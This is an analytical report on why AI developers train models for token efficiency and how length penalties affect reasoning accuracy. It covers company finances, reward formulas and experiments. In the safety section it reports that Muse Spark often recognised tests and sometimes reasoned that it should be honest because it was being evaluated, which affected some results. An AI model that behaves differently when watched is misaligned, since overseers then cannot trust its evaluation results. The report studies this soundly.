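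At margins like these, the direct saving gives Anthropic little reason to shorten work that customers pay for by the token. Most of its third-quarter revenue came from token consumption and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If a model writes one dollar less of billed tokens, Anthropic loses that dollar of revenue and saves perhaps 18 cents in costs. If every task used 20% fewer tokens at the same prices, customers would have to run 25% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same gross profit. Cheaper tasks might attract that much extra use, but the gain would come from the extra sales.

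A subscription charges a flat fee instead. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and runs the thirty-step agent task, which costs $1.63 at Sol's launch prices. If serving costs the provider 18% of the list price, each run costs it about 29 cents, and the fee covers 68 runs. A customer who runs the task ten times a day costs the provider $88 a month. If the model were trained to finish in twenty steps, the fee would cover about 109 runs. The provider could also limit its loss without changing the model, by capping usage or charging heavy users by the token. The 18% is an average over all of Anthropic's business and may not be close to the figure for any one plan, but the example shows why agents use up a flat fee much faster than occasional questions do.

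Anthropic uses more compute for research and development than for serving customers. Some of it goes to reinforcement learning, where shorter attempts also save money. A length penalty at Anthropic could therefore be meant to reduce the cost of training as much as the cost of serving, but the public figures don't separate the compute used for reinforcement learning from that used for pretraining, where shorter outputs save nothing.

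### Why the pressure is greater at OpenAI

OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. Its revenue was $5.7 billion, and its cost of revenue, mainly inference, was $3.5 billion. These figures, which OpenAI gave its shareholders, come from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*.

Serving and related costs thus took about 61 cents of each dollar at OpenAI, more than three times the estimate for Anthropic. One likely reason is ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers free or for a monthly fee. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by a quarter and the companies may classify costs differently, including the cost of computing for free users.

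If OpenAI cut its cost of revenue by 10% without losing sales, it would save $350 million a quarter and raise its gross margin to about 45%. That is a strong reason to economise on serving, but the saving would have reduced the company's $9.3 billion operating loss that quarter by less than 4%. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the same quarter, which brought research and serving together to $12.1 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports total spending of $34 billion for the whole of 2025, based on audited accounts.

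### Scarce chips and fixed commitments

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A company pays such a premium when it needs more capacity than it has already arranged. While the shortage lasts, a shorter answer saves more than it would at Anthropic's average compute price, because Anthropic can give up its most expensive hardware first.

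The premium may be temporary. Dina cites a view at *TechCrunch* that the fall in Anthropic's margin was probably short-lived, linked to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity from data centers that others run for it. It will also lease Broadcom chips from a new company funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, in a $63 billion deal with deliveries starting in 2027. If Anthropic wants shorter outputs mainly because compute is scarce, that reason should weaken as the new capacity arrives.

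It could even reverse. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and Rubio-Licht reports that around $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. OpenAI's commitments to cloud providers were an estimated $665 billion at the end of 2025, according to 龙. Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute target rose from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation, which also lowered the company's forecast cash burn to $278 billion.

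Once a company has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, a shorter answer saves little money. It frees capacity, which is valuable only if another customer wants it. Anthropic's revenue is "primarily consumption-based", and much of it comes without long-term contracts, so its customers don't have to use the capacity it has ordered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's cloud commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows. If chips sat idle, a company that charges per token would gain from longer answers as long as customers kept paying for them, and a subscription provider would have less reason to ration long answers.

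The strength of the pressure therefore changes with how the customer pays and how scarce chips are.

| | Chips are scarce | Chips are idle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays per token | Shorter work frees capacity for other paying customers | Longer work brings in revenue at little extra cost |
| Customer pays a flat fee | Shorter work frees capacity and reduces losses on heavy users | Shorter work saves mostly electricity |

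In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was on the scarce side of the table, judging by the price it paid for extra compute.

### Growing demand and cheaper computation

Customers' spending has risen fast enough to give them their own reasons to want models that use fewer tokens. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means, if Anthropic uses the usual definition, that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Over the previous twelve months, about 1,900 customers had each brought in more than $1 million, and about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million. *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) connects developers' efforts to raise token efficiency with the enormous bills that business users face.

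Those customers can also save money by switching to cheaper models. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, describes mid-tier models with 90% of the capability of the most expensive ones at a sixth of the cost. A developer that wants to keep selling its largest model has to make the extra capability worth the extra cost, for example by making the model use fewer tokens per task or by lowering its price.

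Cheaper computation would ease the cost pressure on providers even if their models' outputs stayed the same. Hess cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to halve the cost of inference. If that saving applied to all of OpenAI's first-quarter cost of revenue, the gross margin would rise from 39% to about 69%. To save as much through training alone, OpenAI would have to train its models to do the same work with roughly half the computation.

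Something similar may already have happened at Anthropic. The economist Brad DeLong relays an estimate that its gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year as its hardware and software improved. That would mean the cost of serving fell from about 62 cents per dollar of inference revenue to less than 30. Anthropic hasn't confirmed these figures, and changes in price or customer mix could explain part of the rise, but a rise is consistent with the low serving share in its first-half results.

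Growth in use can outweigh these savings. If token volume rose 25-fold, as in Martindale's headline, and the cost per token halved, a provider's serving bill would still grow more than twelvefold. Revenue from metered sales rises with volume and can cover the larger bill, but revenue from free services and flat-fee plans doesn't. A company with many free or flat-fee users could therefore halve its cost per token and still have good reason to train its models to write less.

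## What developers say they train for

Meta put the first version of Muse Spark into its own assistant, Meta AI, in April 2026, three months before it began selling access to its models. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that serving reasoning to billions of users "requires efficient use of reasoning tokens". One of its two methods for achieving this is a penalty during reinforcement learning, where training "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". Because Meta gives the penalty and the reason for it together, this is direct evidence that the demands of serving a model can affect its training objective.

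The reason fits Meta's position at the time. The company did not yet charge customers for tokens, so extra reasoning raised its costs without bringing in direct revenue.

### Three phases of reasoning length

On some tests, such as the high-school math contest AIME, Meta saw the length of Muse Spark's reasoning change in three phases during training. At first the model improved by thinking longer. A penalty for long reasoning then led it to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. It then lengthened its solutions again, and its performance rose further.

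Meta doesn't explain the phases, but a fixed penalty could produce all three. While the model gets many answers wrong, longer thinking can add more reward through correct answers than the penalty takes away. Once most answers are right, the easiest way to raise the reward is to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. After the model has learned to do that, it can use more tokens on the problems it still gets wrong. Switching the penalty on partway through training could also produce the first two phases, because reasoning would grow until then and shrink afterwards. Meta doesn't give the penalty's size or timing.

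The third phase means that a model trained with a length penalty can still end up reasoning at length. But AIME is a favourable case, because a program can mark its whole-number answers, so training can reward a check that corrects an error. Meta shows no equivalent result for work that is harder to grade, such as research reports. It also does not show a training run without the penalty, so readers cannot tell how the penalty affected accuracy.

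Meta's other method, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, suggests that the company wanted to limit delay on hard questions as well as cost on ordinary ones. In this mode, several agents reason about a problem in parallel, so the model can do more reasoning without a large increase in delay. The agents still have to generate all their tokens, so a company concerned only with its computing bill would have less reason to offer this mode.

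Meta does not mention any number of reasoning tokens that the model could use without penalty. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, might suggest there was one, because it describes Meta as penalizing "excessive" reasoning tokens. The same article lists training methods among the things Meta did not disclose.

### What OpenAI says about GPT-5.6

OpenAI says less about its training method. In its July 2026 post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, it writes that it optimizes "for both task success and efficiency" in training, and that this shapes the model to take "a more direct path through a task". The second phrase suggests that the objective covers the steps an agent takes as well as the length of its reasoning.

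OpenAI could get this result by using a length or step penalty, training the model to imitate the shortest successful attempts, or ranking the shorter of two correct attempts higher. Each method would make efficiency part of the objective, but they could affect unscored checks differently. OpenAI doesn't say which it used or how much success it would give up for a given saving.

OpenAI gives two reasons for wanting efficiency. The first is access: it has a billion active users and more than two million business customers, and it describes efficiency as central to bringing the benefits of AI to everyone. The second is that demand for its models is growing faster than its computing capacity. OpenAI mentions this shortage when it discusses the software that runs its models, not when it discusses training. A company short of chips would plausibly have the shortage in mind during training too,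 but OpenAI is less explicit about this than Meta.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes the training aim in similar terms and cites comparisons with rival models as evidence. On the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Sol at its "max" effort setting scored 80, 2.8 points above Claude Fable 5, using less than half as many output tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it scored 62.6% against 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, using 85% fewer output tokens.

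These comparisons show that Sol was economical, but they can't isolate the effect of training for efficiency, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training. They also divide text into tokens differently, so a token represents a slightly different amount of text for each model.

The cost and speed figures in the announcement need more caution than the token counts. OpenAI estimated them from its models' behavior in production and offline simulations, and warns that real results may vary substantially. It also simulated speed at its fast service level but cost at its regular prices, so the two sets of figures don't describe the same service.

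Some of the largest savings required no change to the model. In a guide for developers, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the standard harness. OpenAI then changed the harness to let the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history. The score rose to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

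### Fewer steps and tool calls

According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 to choose the faster or simpler way to do something on a computer, and the model can issue several actions in one turn.

Putting several actions in one step saves money even if the agent does the same work. The thirty-step task from the first section cost $1.63 at Sol's launch prices. Doing the same thirty actions in ten steps of three, with the same total writing and tool results, would cost about $1.11, because the model would re-read its history nine times instead of twenty-nine. Doing only twenty of the actions, one per step, would cost $1.02. Both runs take fewer steps and save similar amounts, but only the second skips any work, so a lower step count is poor evidence that an agent has become less thorough.

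Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's engineers found that it made roughly 20% fewer tool calls and used about 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2, the trade publication Verdict reported. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, advertises "fewer unnecessary turns" in long coding tasks. This implies that Meta can tell which turns are unnecessary, which is hard when a grader can't detect every error a turn might have caught.

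The savings figures are Meta's own, and they are hard to relate to the model's quality. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Meta lists 75.4 for version 1.3 and 55.0 for version 1.2, but it ran the new version at its "max" effort setting and the old one at "xhigh". If Meta measured the savings at matching settings, the savings and the higher score come from different comparisons, and a customer should not expect to get both in full.

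Meta's incentive to seek those savings depends on the price a customer pays. Muse Spark 1.3 has the same standard output price as version 1.1, but customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products pay only 20 cents per million tokens, less than a twentieth of the standard price. Meta therefore has much more reason to want shorter work for these customers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch announcement included a similar claim from a customer. Fabian Hedin, a co-founder of the app-building service Lovable, said the model took roughly 25% fewer steps and made 35–48% fewer tool calls than "the prior model". He also said that projects succeeded more often and that runs got stuck 15% less. These numbers come from real use, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but OpenAI chose the testimonial, and it includes no sample size or method.

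Tool calls by Lovable's agents fell by more than steps did, so calls per step must have fallen too, by between 13% and 31%. If the agents had only grouped the same calls into fewer steps, calls per step would have risen. They may have stopped making redundant calls or skipped some useful ones.

Lovable's figures may also reflect how it counts tool calls. GPT-5.6 can write short programs that coordinate tools, process the intermediate results and return only the relevant ones to the model. If Lovable counts each program as one call, its figures would fall even if the tools ran just as often. A higher success rate suggests that the agents dropped little that Lovable measures, but they could still have skipped a check for faults that appear only once the app is in use.

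### Reward terms in technical reports

Some developers publish the reward formula itself. An early example is Kimi k1.5, the reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in January 2025. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a report on a model that processes live audio and video, adapts Kimi's length reward "to improve token efficiency". The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets a length score:

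s = (0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)) · min(1, (ℓ_max − ℓ_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the attempt's length, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group. If the attempts differ widely in length, the shortest gets 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct attempt always receives s, but a wrong one receives it only when s is negative. The model can therefore lose points for a long wrong answer but can't gain any for a short one.

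The last factor keeps small differences in length from causing large differences in reward. Without it, the shortest attempt would score a full point more than the longest even if they were only ten tokens apart. The constant τ limits the penalty to 1/τ per extra token. When the shortest and longest attempts differ by more than τ tokens, the penalty per token falls below 1/τ, so it is smallest on problems where the model's attempts vary most in length.

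The developers of MiniCPM-o 4.5 left out the reward for brevity for the first 480 training steps so that the model would learn faster. In effect, they trained it to solve problems first and then to solve them briefly. Muse Spark's first two phases appear to follow much the same pattern, whether or not Meta used such a schedule.

*FrogNano* (2026) describes a different penalty for a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. A run that completes its task earns 1 point if the agent writes no more than N tokens. A longer successful run earns

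1 − α·ln(n/N)

where n is the number of tokens the agent wrote and α sets the strength of the penalty. Failed runs earn nothing, whatever their length. A run that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns or time gets half a point.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from N to 2N tokens increases it as much as going from 2N to 4N, so an extra test adds less to the penalty in a run that is already long. This should discourage checks on large tasks less than a fixed penalty per token would. The penalty kept the average amount of writing down throughout training.

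The training setup also avoids a problem with the GRPO algorithm, which can magnify even a tiny length penalty when every attempt at a problem succeeds. FrogNano's developers discard any group of attempts that all earned the same reward before the penalty is applied, so the agent never learns from a group in which only length differed. In groups with both successes and failures, the penalty still favours shorter successes.

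Both designs avoid rewarding short failures. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what can happen without that protection. Its developers trained a model to write queries and compared several rewards from the same starting point. With a reward for quality alone, the share of good output rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, and the median chain of thought grew from 52 tokens to 62. They then subtracted a length penalty from every attempt, right or wrong.

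At first, quality reached 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. As training continued, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below where it had started, and the rate of serious failures rose from 8.5% to 10.5%. A developer who had stopped early would have reported a large saving with little harm. The reasoning was very short even before the penalty, so the size of the loss may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens. The more general lesson is that a penalty can look harmless at one point in training and harmful later.

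DeepSeek uses length penalties to create its effort settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, each with three modes: one that answers without reasoning, Think High and Think Max. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave each mode its own length penalty and context limit, which led to different lengths of reasoning. The paper does not give the penalty values. DeepSeek says the purpose is to offer different amounts of reasoning, and it does not present the penalties as a way to reduce its serving costs.

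DeepSeek also begins Think Max with an instruction to use the "absolute maximum" of effort "with no shortcuts permitted", test the logic against edge cases, and leave no assumption unchecked. Some of the extra care in this mode therefore comes from the prompt. A customer could try adding a similar request in a cheaper mode, though DeepSeek trained the model for that mode with a different length penalty.

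DeepSeek's length penalties are harder to trace in its final models because it applies them at an earlier stage, when it trains separate specialist models for areas such as math and programming. It then trains one new model to imitate more than ten of these specialists on text that the new model writes itself. The training objective for this last stage measures only how far the new model's predictions are from those of the specialists. It contains no term for length, but the new model still learns how long the specialists tend to reason.

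DeepSeek also changed how it grades work that automatic tests can't score. The model being trained grades its own work against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains its grading as well. A length penalty may then remove useful checks from this work if the criteria don't reward them, for example by asking whether the model verified its sources.

| Model | Length or efficiency in training | Stated reason | What the developer reports |
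|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Penalty on thinking time | Serving billions of users | Reasoning grew, shrank and grew again on some tests |
| GPT-5.6 | Efficiency alongside task success | Wide access; scarce computing capacity | Fewer output tokens than rival models |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Score relative to other attempts at the same prompt | Token efficiency | Left out for the first 480 steps to speed up learning |
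| FrogNano | Logarithmic penalty on long successful runs | Discouraging unnecessarily long runs | Less writing throughout training |
| RecGPT-Mobile-V2, one experimental version | Penalty on every attempt | Testing different rewards | Reasoning nearly vanished and quality fell |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Different penalty for each mode | Different amounts of reasoning | Different reasoning lengths |

These accounts show that some developers, including companies that serve very large numbers of people, include efficiency in their training objectives. Anthropic has also named model training as one way it makes its models less verbose.

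There is less evidence about developers' motives. Meta connects its penalty to the scale of its service, and OpenAI nearly does the same. The other developers give reasons that would apply even if running the models cost nothing. FrogNano is small and cheap to run, and its developers may have penalized length partly because long runs hit the limits on context and time.

Developers disclose least about how strongly they train models to save tokens. Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek publish no number from which an outsider could work out how much correctness they would give up to save a thousand tokens. A published formula doesn't help much either if it leaves out the constants.

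A company's earlier use of a length reward also doesn't reliably predict how much its later models will write. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, roughly twice the median of 63 million, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

### What the safety documents test

Developers usually publish a system card or safety report with a new model, and these could show whether training for efficiency affects honesty or care. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the same day as the launch announcement. The card's training section says that reinforcement learning teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It does not mention length, steps or efficiency, although OpenAI advertised that day that it had trained the models to do more with each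 token.

The card does address length in scoring. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions, awards points for meeting criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. To correct for this, OpenAI subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the standard version of the test, the correction is 2.99 points per 500 characters. It applies only to the final answer, not the reasoning.

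| Test | Model | Average length (characters) | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.5 | 2,289 | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,751 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

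On the first two tests, Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter than GPT-5.5's and met fewer of the criteria, but they scored higher once OpenAI adjusted for length. Sol may have left out medical information that a patient would have wanted, or only extra material that happened to match a criterion, and the average scores aren't enough to tell which. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, Sol's answers were shorter and scored higher even before the adjustment. OpenAI considers this version more informative and thinks the original HealthBench is close to the limit of what it can measure.

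OpenAI makes the correction because needlessly long answers are less useful and padding can inflate scores. Serving cost is not one of its reasons. Even so, a company that used corrected scores to choose between candidate versions of a model would tend to pick the one that gives shorter answers, so its product could become more concise even if brevity was never part of the reward.

The card also includes a test of whether an agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. Sol avoided overwriting slightly less often than GPT-5.5 but matched it on a combined measure of avoiding damage and completing the task. Efficiency training is only one possible cause of the small drop. Another is that OpenAI removed the extra instructions to be cautious that it had given earlier models, because it wanted GPT-5.6 to learn caution in training and act more independently.

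OpenAI says the card shows how performance changes across effort settings. This is useful because a single score can hide how a model performs when a user lowers the effort. But the tables for HealthBench and for prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to take over an agent, give one score per model.

Meta's safety reports contain more on honesty. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the first Muse Spark a score of 89.1 on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, compared with 90.3 for GPT-5.4 and 83.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its cheating rate was zero. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that the MASK score rose to 95.7 and that the model's rate of deception on another test fell from 1.6% to 0.1%.

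So a model can score well on honesty after training with a penalty on thinking time. That counts against the idea that any such penalty makes a model dishonest, but it doesn't show what effect this penalty had, since the same model might have scored higher or lower without it. The scores may also overstate the model's honesty. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Muse Spark before its release, found that the model recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

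The first model's results on that scorecard all come from its Thinking mode, except for some refusal tests on the full product. The scorecard has no separate honesty score for Muse Spark's instant mode, where a user would expect the least checking. The report on version 1.1 compares up to three configurations, which differ in their safeguards and refusal training but not in how long the model thinks.

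## Experiments on shorter reasoning and accuracy

Neither Meta nor OpenAI has shown how the same model performs with and without training for brevity. Researchers have made that comparison many times on smaller open models. They mostly used math problems whose answers a program can check, where training for brevity should, in theory, do the least harm.

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) tested a simple penalty on long reasoning at several strengths. They did so partly because a company that has to match a competitor's reasoning model may end up serving its own at a loss. They started from two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger model R1.

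### How the penalty ranks attempts

The model makes eight attempts at each problem. A wrong attempt scores 0 and a correct one scores

1 − α·σ(z), where z = (ℓ − m) / s

Here ℓ is the attempt's length, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty and is below 1, so even a very long correct attempt scores more than a wrong one.

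Suppose α is 0.4 and the model makes four attempts. One is wrong, and the three correct ones take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The correct attempts have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 816, so their z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and their scores are 0.909, 0.8 and 0.691. The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the mean of the others and reinforces the attempts that score above that mean.

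| Attempt | Score | Difference from the others' mean | Difference without the wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.800 | |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.909 | +0.412 | +0.164 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.800 | +0.267 | 0 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.691 | +0.121 | −0.164 |

Training encourages all three correct attempts when the group includes the wrong one, and it encourages the shortest most. If the wrong attempt is removed, training discourages the longest correct attempt. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on problems that the model already solves every time. Each extra token also matters less on problems that take longer to solve. Correct attempts of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens would get the same three scores, so each extra token would lower the score by a tenth as much.

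Accuracy can fall even when every correct attempt scores higher than every wrong one. With the scores in the example, a 3,000-token method that is right 95% of the time averages 0.656, while a 1,000-token method that is right 75% of the time averages 0.682. Training would favour the shorter method, and accuracy would fall by 20 percentage points. Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealised case where the model can learn to answer every training problem correctly with certainty, which real models can't do on hard problems.

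### Results on easy and hard problems

Arora and Zanette trained each model for 100 steps on 3,200 math problems, using five values of α, including zero, which applies no penalty. The zero setting is the fairest baseline because ordinary reinforcement learning changes both accuracy and length by itself. The table gives accuracy and average length for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder problems) and the 2024 AIME contest.

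| Test | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 91.7%, 813 | 88.9%, 249 | 82.3%, 106 |
| MATH-500 | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 83.3%, 1,719 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 | 53.3%, 9,209 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

At α = 0.2, the model wrote 82% less on GSM8K but only 21% less on AIME, as expected from the example. Accuracy also fell more on the easier GSM8K problems, by 4.7 points against 0.4 on AIME. The AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, while GSM8K has over 1,300. Cutting grade-school solutions to 106 tokens evidently led the model to make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

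Training with the penalty set at α = 0.1 cut token use on MATH-500 by 30% compared with the original model and lowered accuracy by about one point. But training without a penalty cut token use by 17%, so more than half of the reduction did not depend on the penalty.

Other ways of shortening the reasoning did worse. When Arora and Zanette trained the larger model to imitate its own shortest correct solutions, its AIME accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%. The original model scored 41.0% when they cut it off at 8,000 tokens. Training the model to prefer its shortest correct solution to its longest lowered its AIME accuracy by 4.4 points and saved almost no tokens on that test.

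### Whether accuracy has to fall

Some researchers report that a model can become much briefer and more accurate at the same time. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a correct answer earns a bonus if it stays within a target length. Their LASER-D method sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them every few training steps. Each target is the shortest length at which at least one attempt is still expected to be correct. With LASER-D, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 28.9% to 34.2%, and it used 64% fewer tokens. A variant called LASER-DE gained 6.1 points.

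Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, go further and argue that the form of the penalty hardly matters. They used the crudest one, a limit of 4,000 tokens beyond which an attempt scores nothing. A similar limit had cost 9.7 points on AIME in the LASER-D experiments. The DLER team, at the chip company NVIDIA, blames such losses on three faults in the training algorithm:

- The limit makes scores noisy, and GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation then distorts the comparison between attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch recovered about 3 points on AIME.
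- The algorithm caps how far one update can change a token's probability. The cap often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning, so the team raised it.
- At first, all 16 attempts scored zero on about half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40%. The team discarded both kinds of group so that training would concentrate on problems where the model was sometimes right.

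With these changes, the two DeepSeek models wrote 77% and 69% less on average across five math tests, and their accuracy rose on every test. During training, their answers shortened quickly and then lengthened again towards the limit, much like the last two phases Meta saw in Muse Spark.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the penalty during training to hold the average answer to a target length, much as LACONIC does. The table lists the AIME 2024 results of all three methods, ordered by the model's accuracy before training.

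| Model | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | LASER-D | 28.9% | 34.2% | 64% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DLER | 29.8% | 34.4% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | LEASH | 31.4% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek 7B | LASER-D | 53.1% | 58.3% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 7B | DLER | 55.4% | 55.6% | 76% |
| Nemotron 8B | DLER | 66.4% | 63.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 32B | LASER-DE | 71.7% | 70.8% | 34% |
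| Qwen3 4B | LEASH, 12,000-token target | 80.8% | 79.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B | LEASH, 8,000-token target | 80.8% | 76.6% | 37% |

Only models that started below 60% gained accuracy, and every model that started above that level lost accuracy. Most of the individual differences are small for a 30-problem test, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The DeepSeek models had learned only by imitation when their "before" scores were measured, so any reinforcement learning might improve them, with or without a length penalty.

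Arora and Zanette's control supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised their smaller model's GSM8K accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8% and nearly doubled the average length of its answers, from 676 tokens to 1,283. With a mild penalty of α = 0.05, the answers averaged 774 tokens and accuracy was 85.2%. The training seems to have made the model more accurate, and the penalty shortened its answers. If the penalized model were compared only with the original, the accuracy gain could look like an effect of the penalty.

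The largest LASER gain was also smaller when other teams measured it. The LEASH and DLER teams tested the released 1.5-billion-parameter LASER-DE model and found AIME gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points, compared with the 6.1 points its developers reported. They also found token savings of about half, compared with the reported 64%. Differences in test settings may explain part of the gap.

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the Nemotron model's loss of accuracy to public training data that was too easy for it. They brought its AIME accuracy back to 66.7% by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down, to the original model, but the average reduction in length across their five tests fell from about 55% to 46%. They also tried several other penalties with their improved algorithm and found that each one only traded accuracy for length at a different rate. So even the strongest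 evidence for shortening reasoning without losing accuracy shows a trade-off once the training works well. A poorly optimised model can become both more concise and more accurate, but a company's best model has probably had far more reinforcement learning than the small DeepSeek models.

Modestly shortening answers may still cause little or no loss of accuracy. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) shortened the answers of three stronger Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, by 23% to 28%. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed level or rose by about a point. They reported each model at a different point in training, which may make the results look better than they are.

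The models did worse on a second measure, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. It fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, from 86.7% to 83.3%, and from 83.3% to 76.7%, a loss of one problem for each of the first two models and two for the third. If the drop is real, the models with shortened reasoning have become more consistent on problems they could already solve but less likely to find an unusual solution to a hard one.

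### How training collapses

A length penalty that is too strong can destroy accuracy. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* with a bonus that shrinks as answers get longer. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 + α/√ℓ, where ℓ is its length in tokens. At α = 4, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its score from 1.2 to 1.4, but shortening one from 10,000 tokens to 6,400 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.05.

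At that setting, the 7-billion-parameter model used 87% fewer tokens on GSM8K and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while its AIME accuracy rose by a point. At α = 10, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78.9% on MATH-500 and from 54.7% to 42.3% on AIME.

The formula shows why the fading bonus doesn't prevent this. At α = 10, a correct answer scores 1.87 if it is 133 tokens long and 1.22 if it is 2,000 tokens long. A very short method can therefore get the same average reward as the longer one while being right only about two-thirds as often.

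The training algorithm can also make accuracy collapse when the penalty looks weak. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the strength of the penalty when every attempt is correct. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy fall sharply when they added this step to their own method. The LASER-D team used GRPO when it retested Arora and Zanette's reward on the smaller model. Average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 53.3% with α at 0.05 and to 53.0% with α at 0.4, and the answers were almost equally short. A likely reason the eightfold change in α made so little difference is that the division cancelled it.

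Penalizing the length of wrong answers also teaches the model to give up sooner. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the penalty gives the shortest one the best score, whereas without it they would all score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. GRPO's division then makes even a tiny difference in score count as much as a large one. Giving up sooner makes the model wrong more often, which produces more groups in which only length affects the score.

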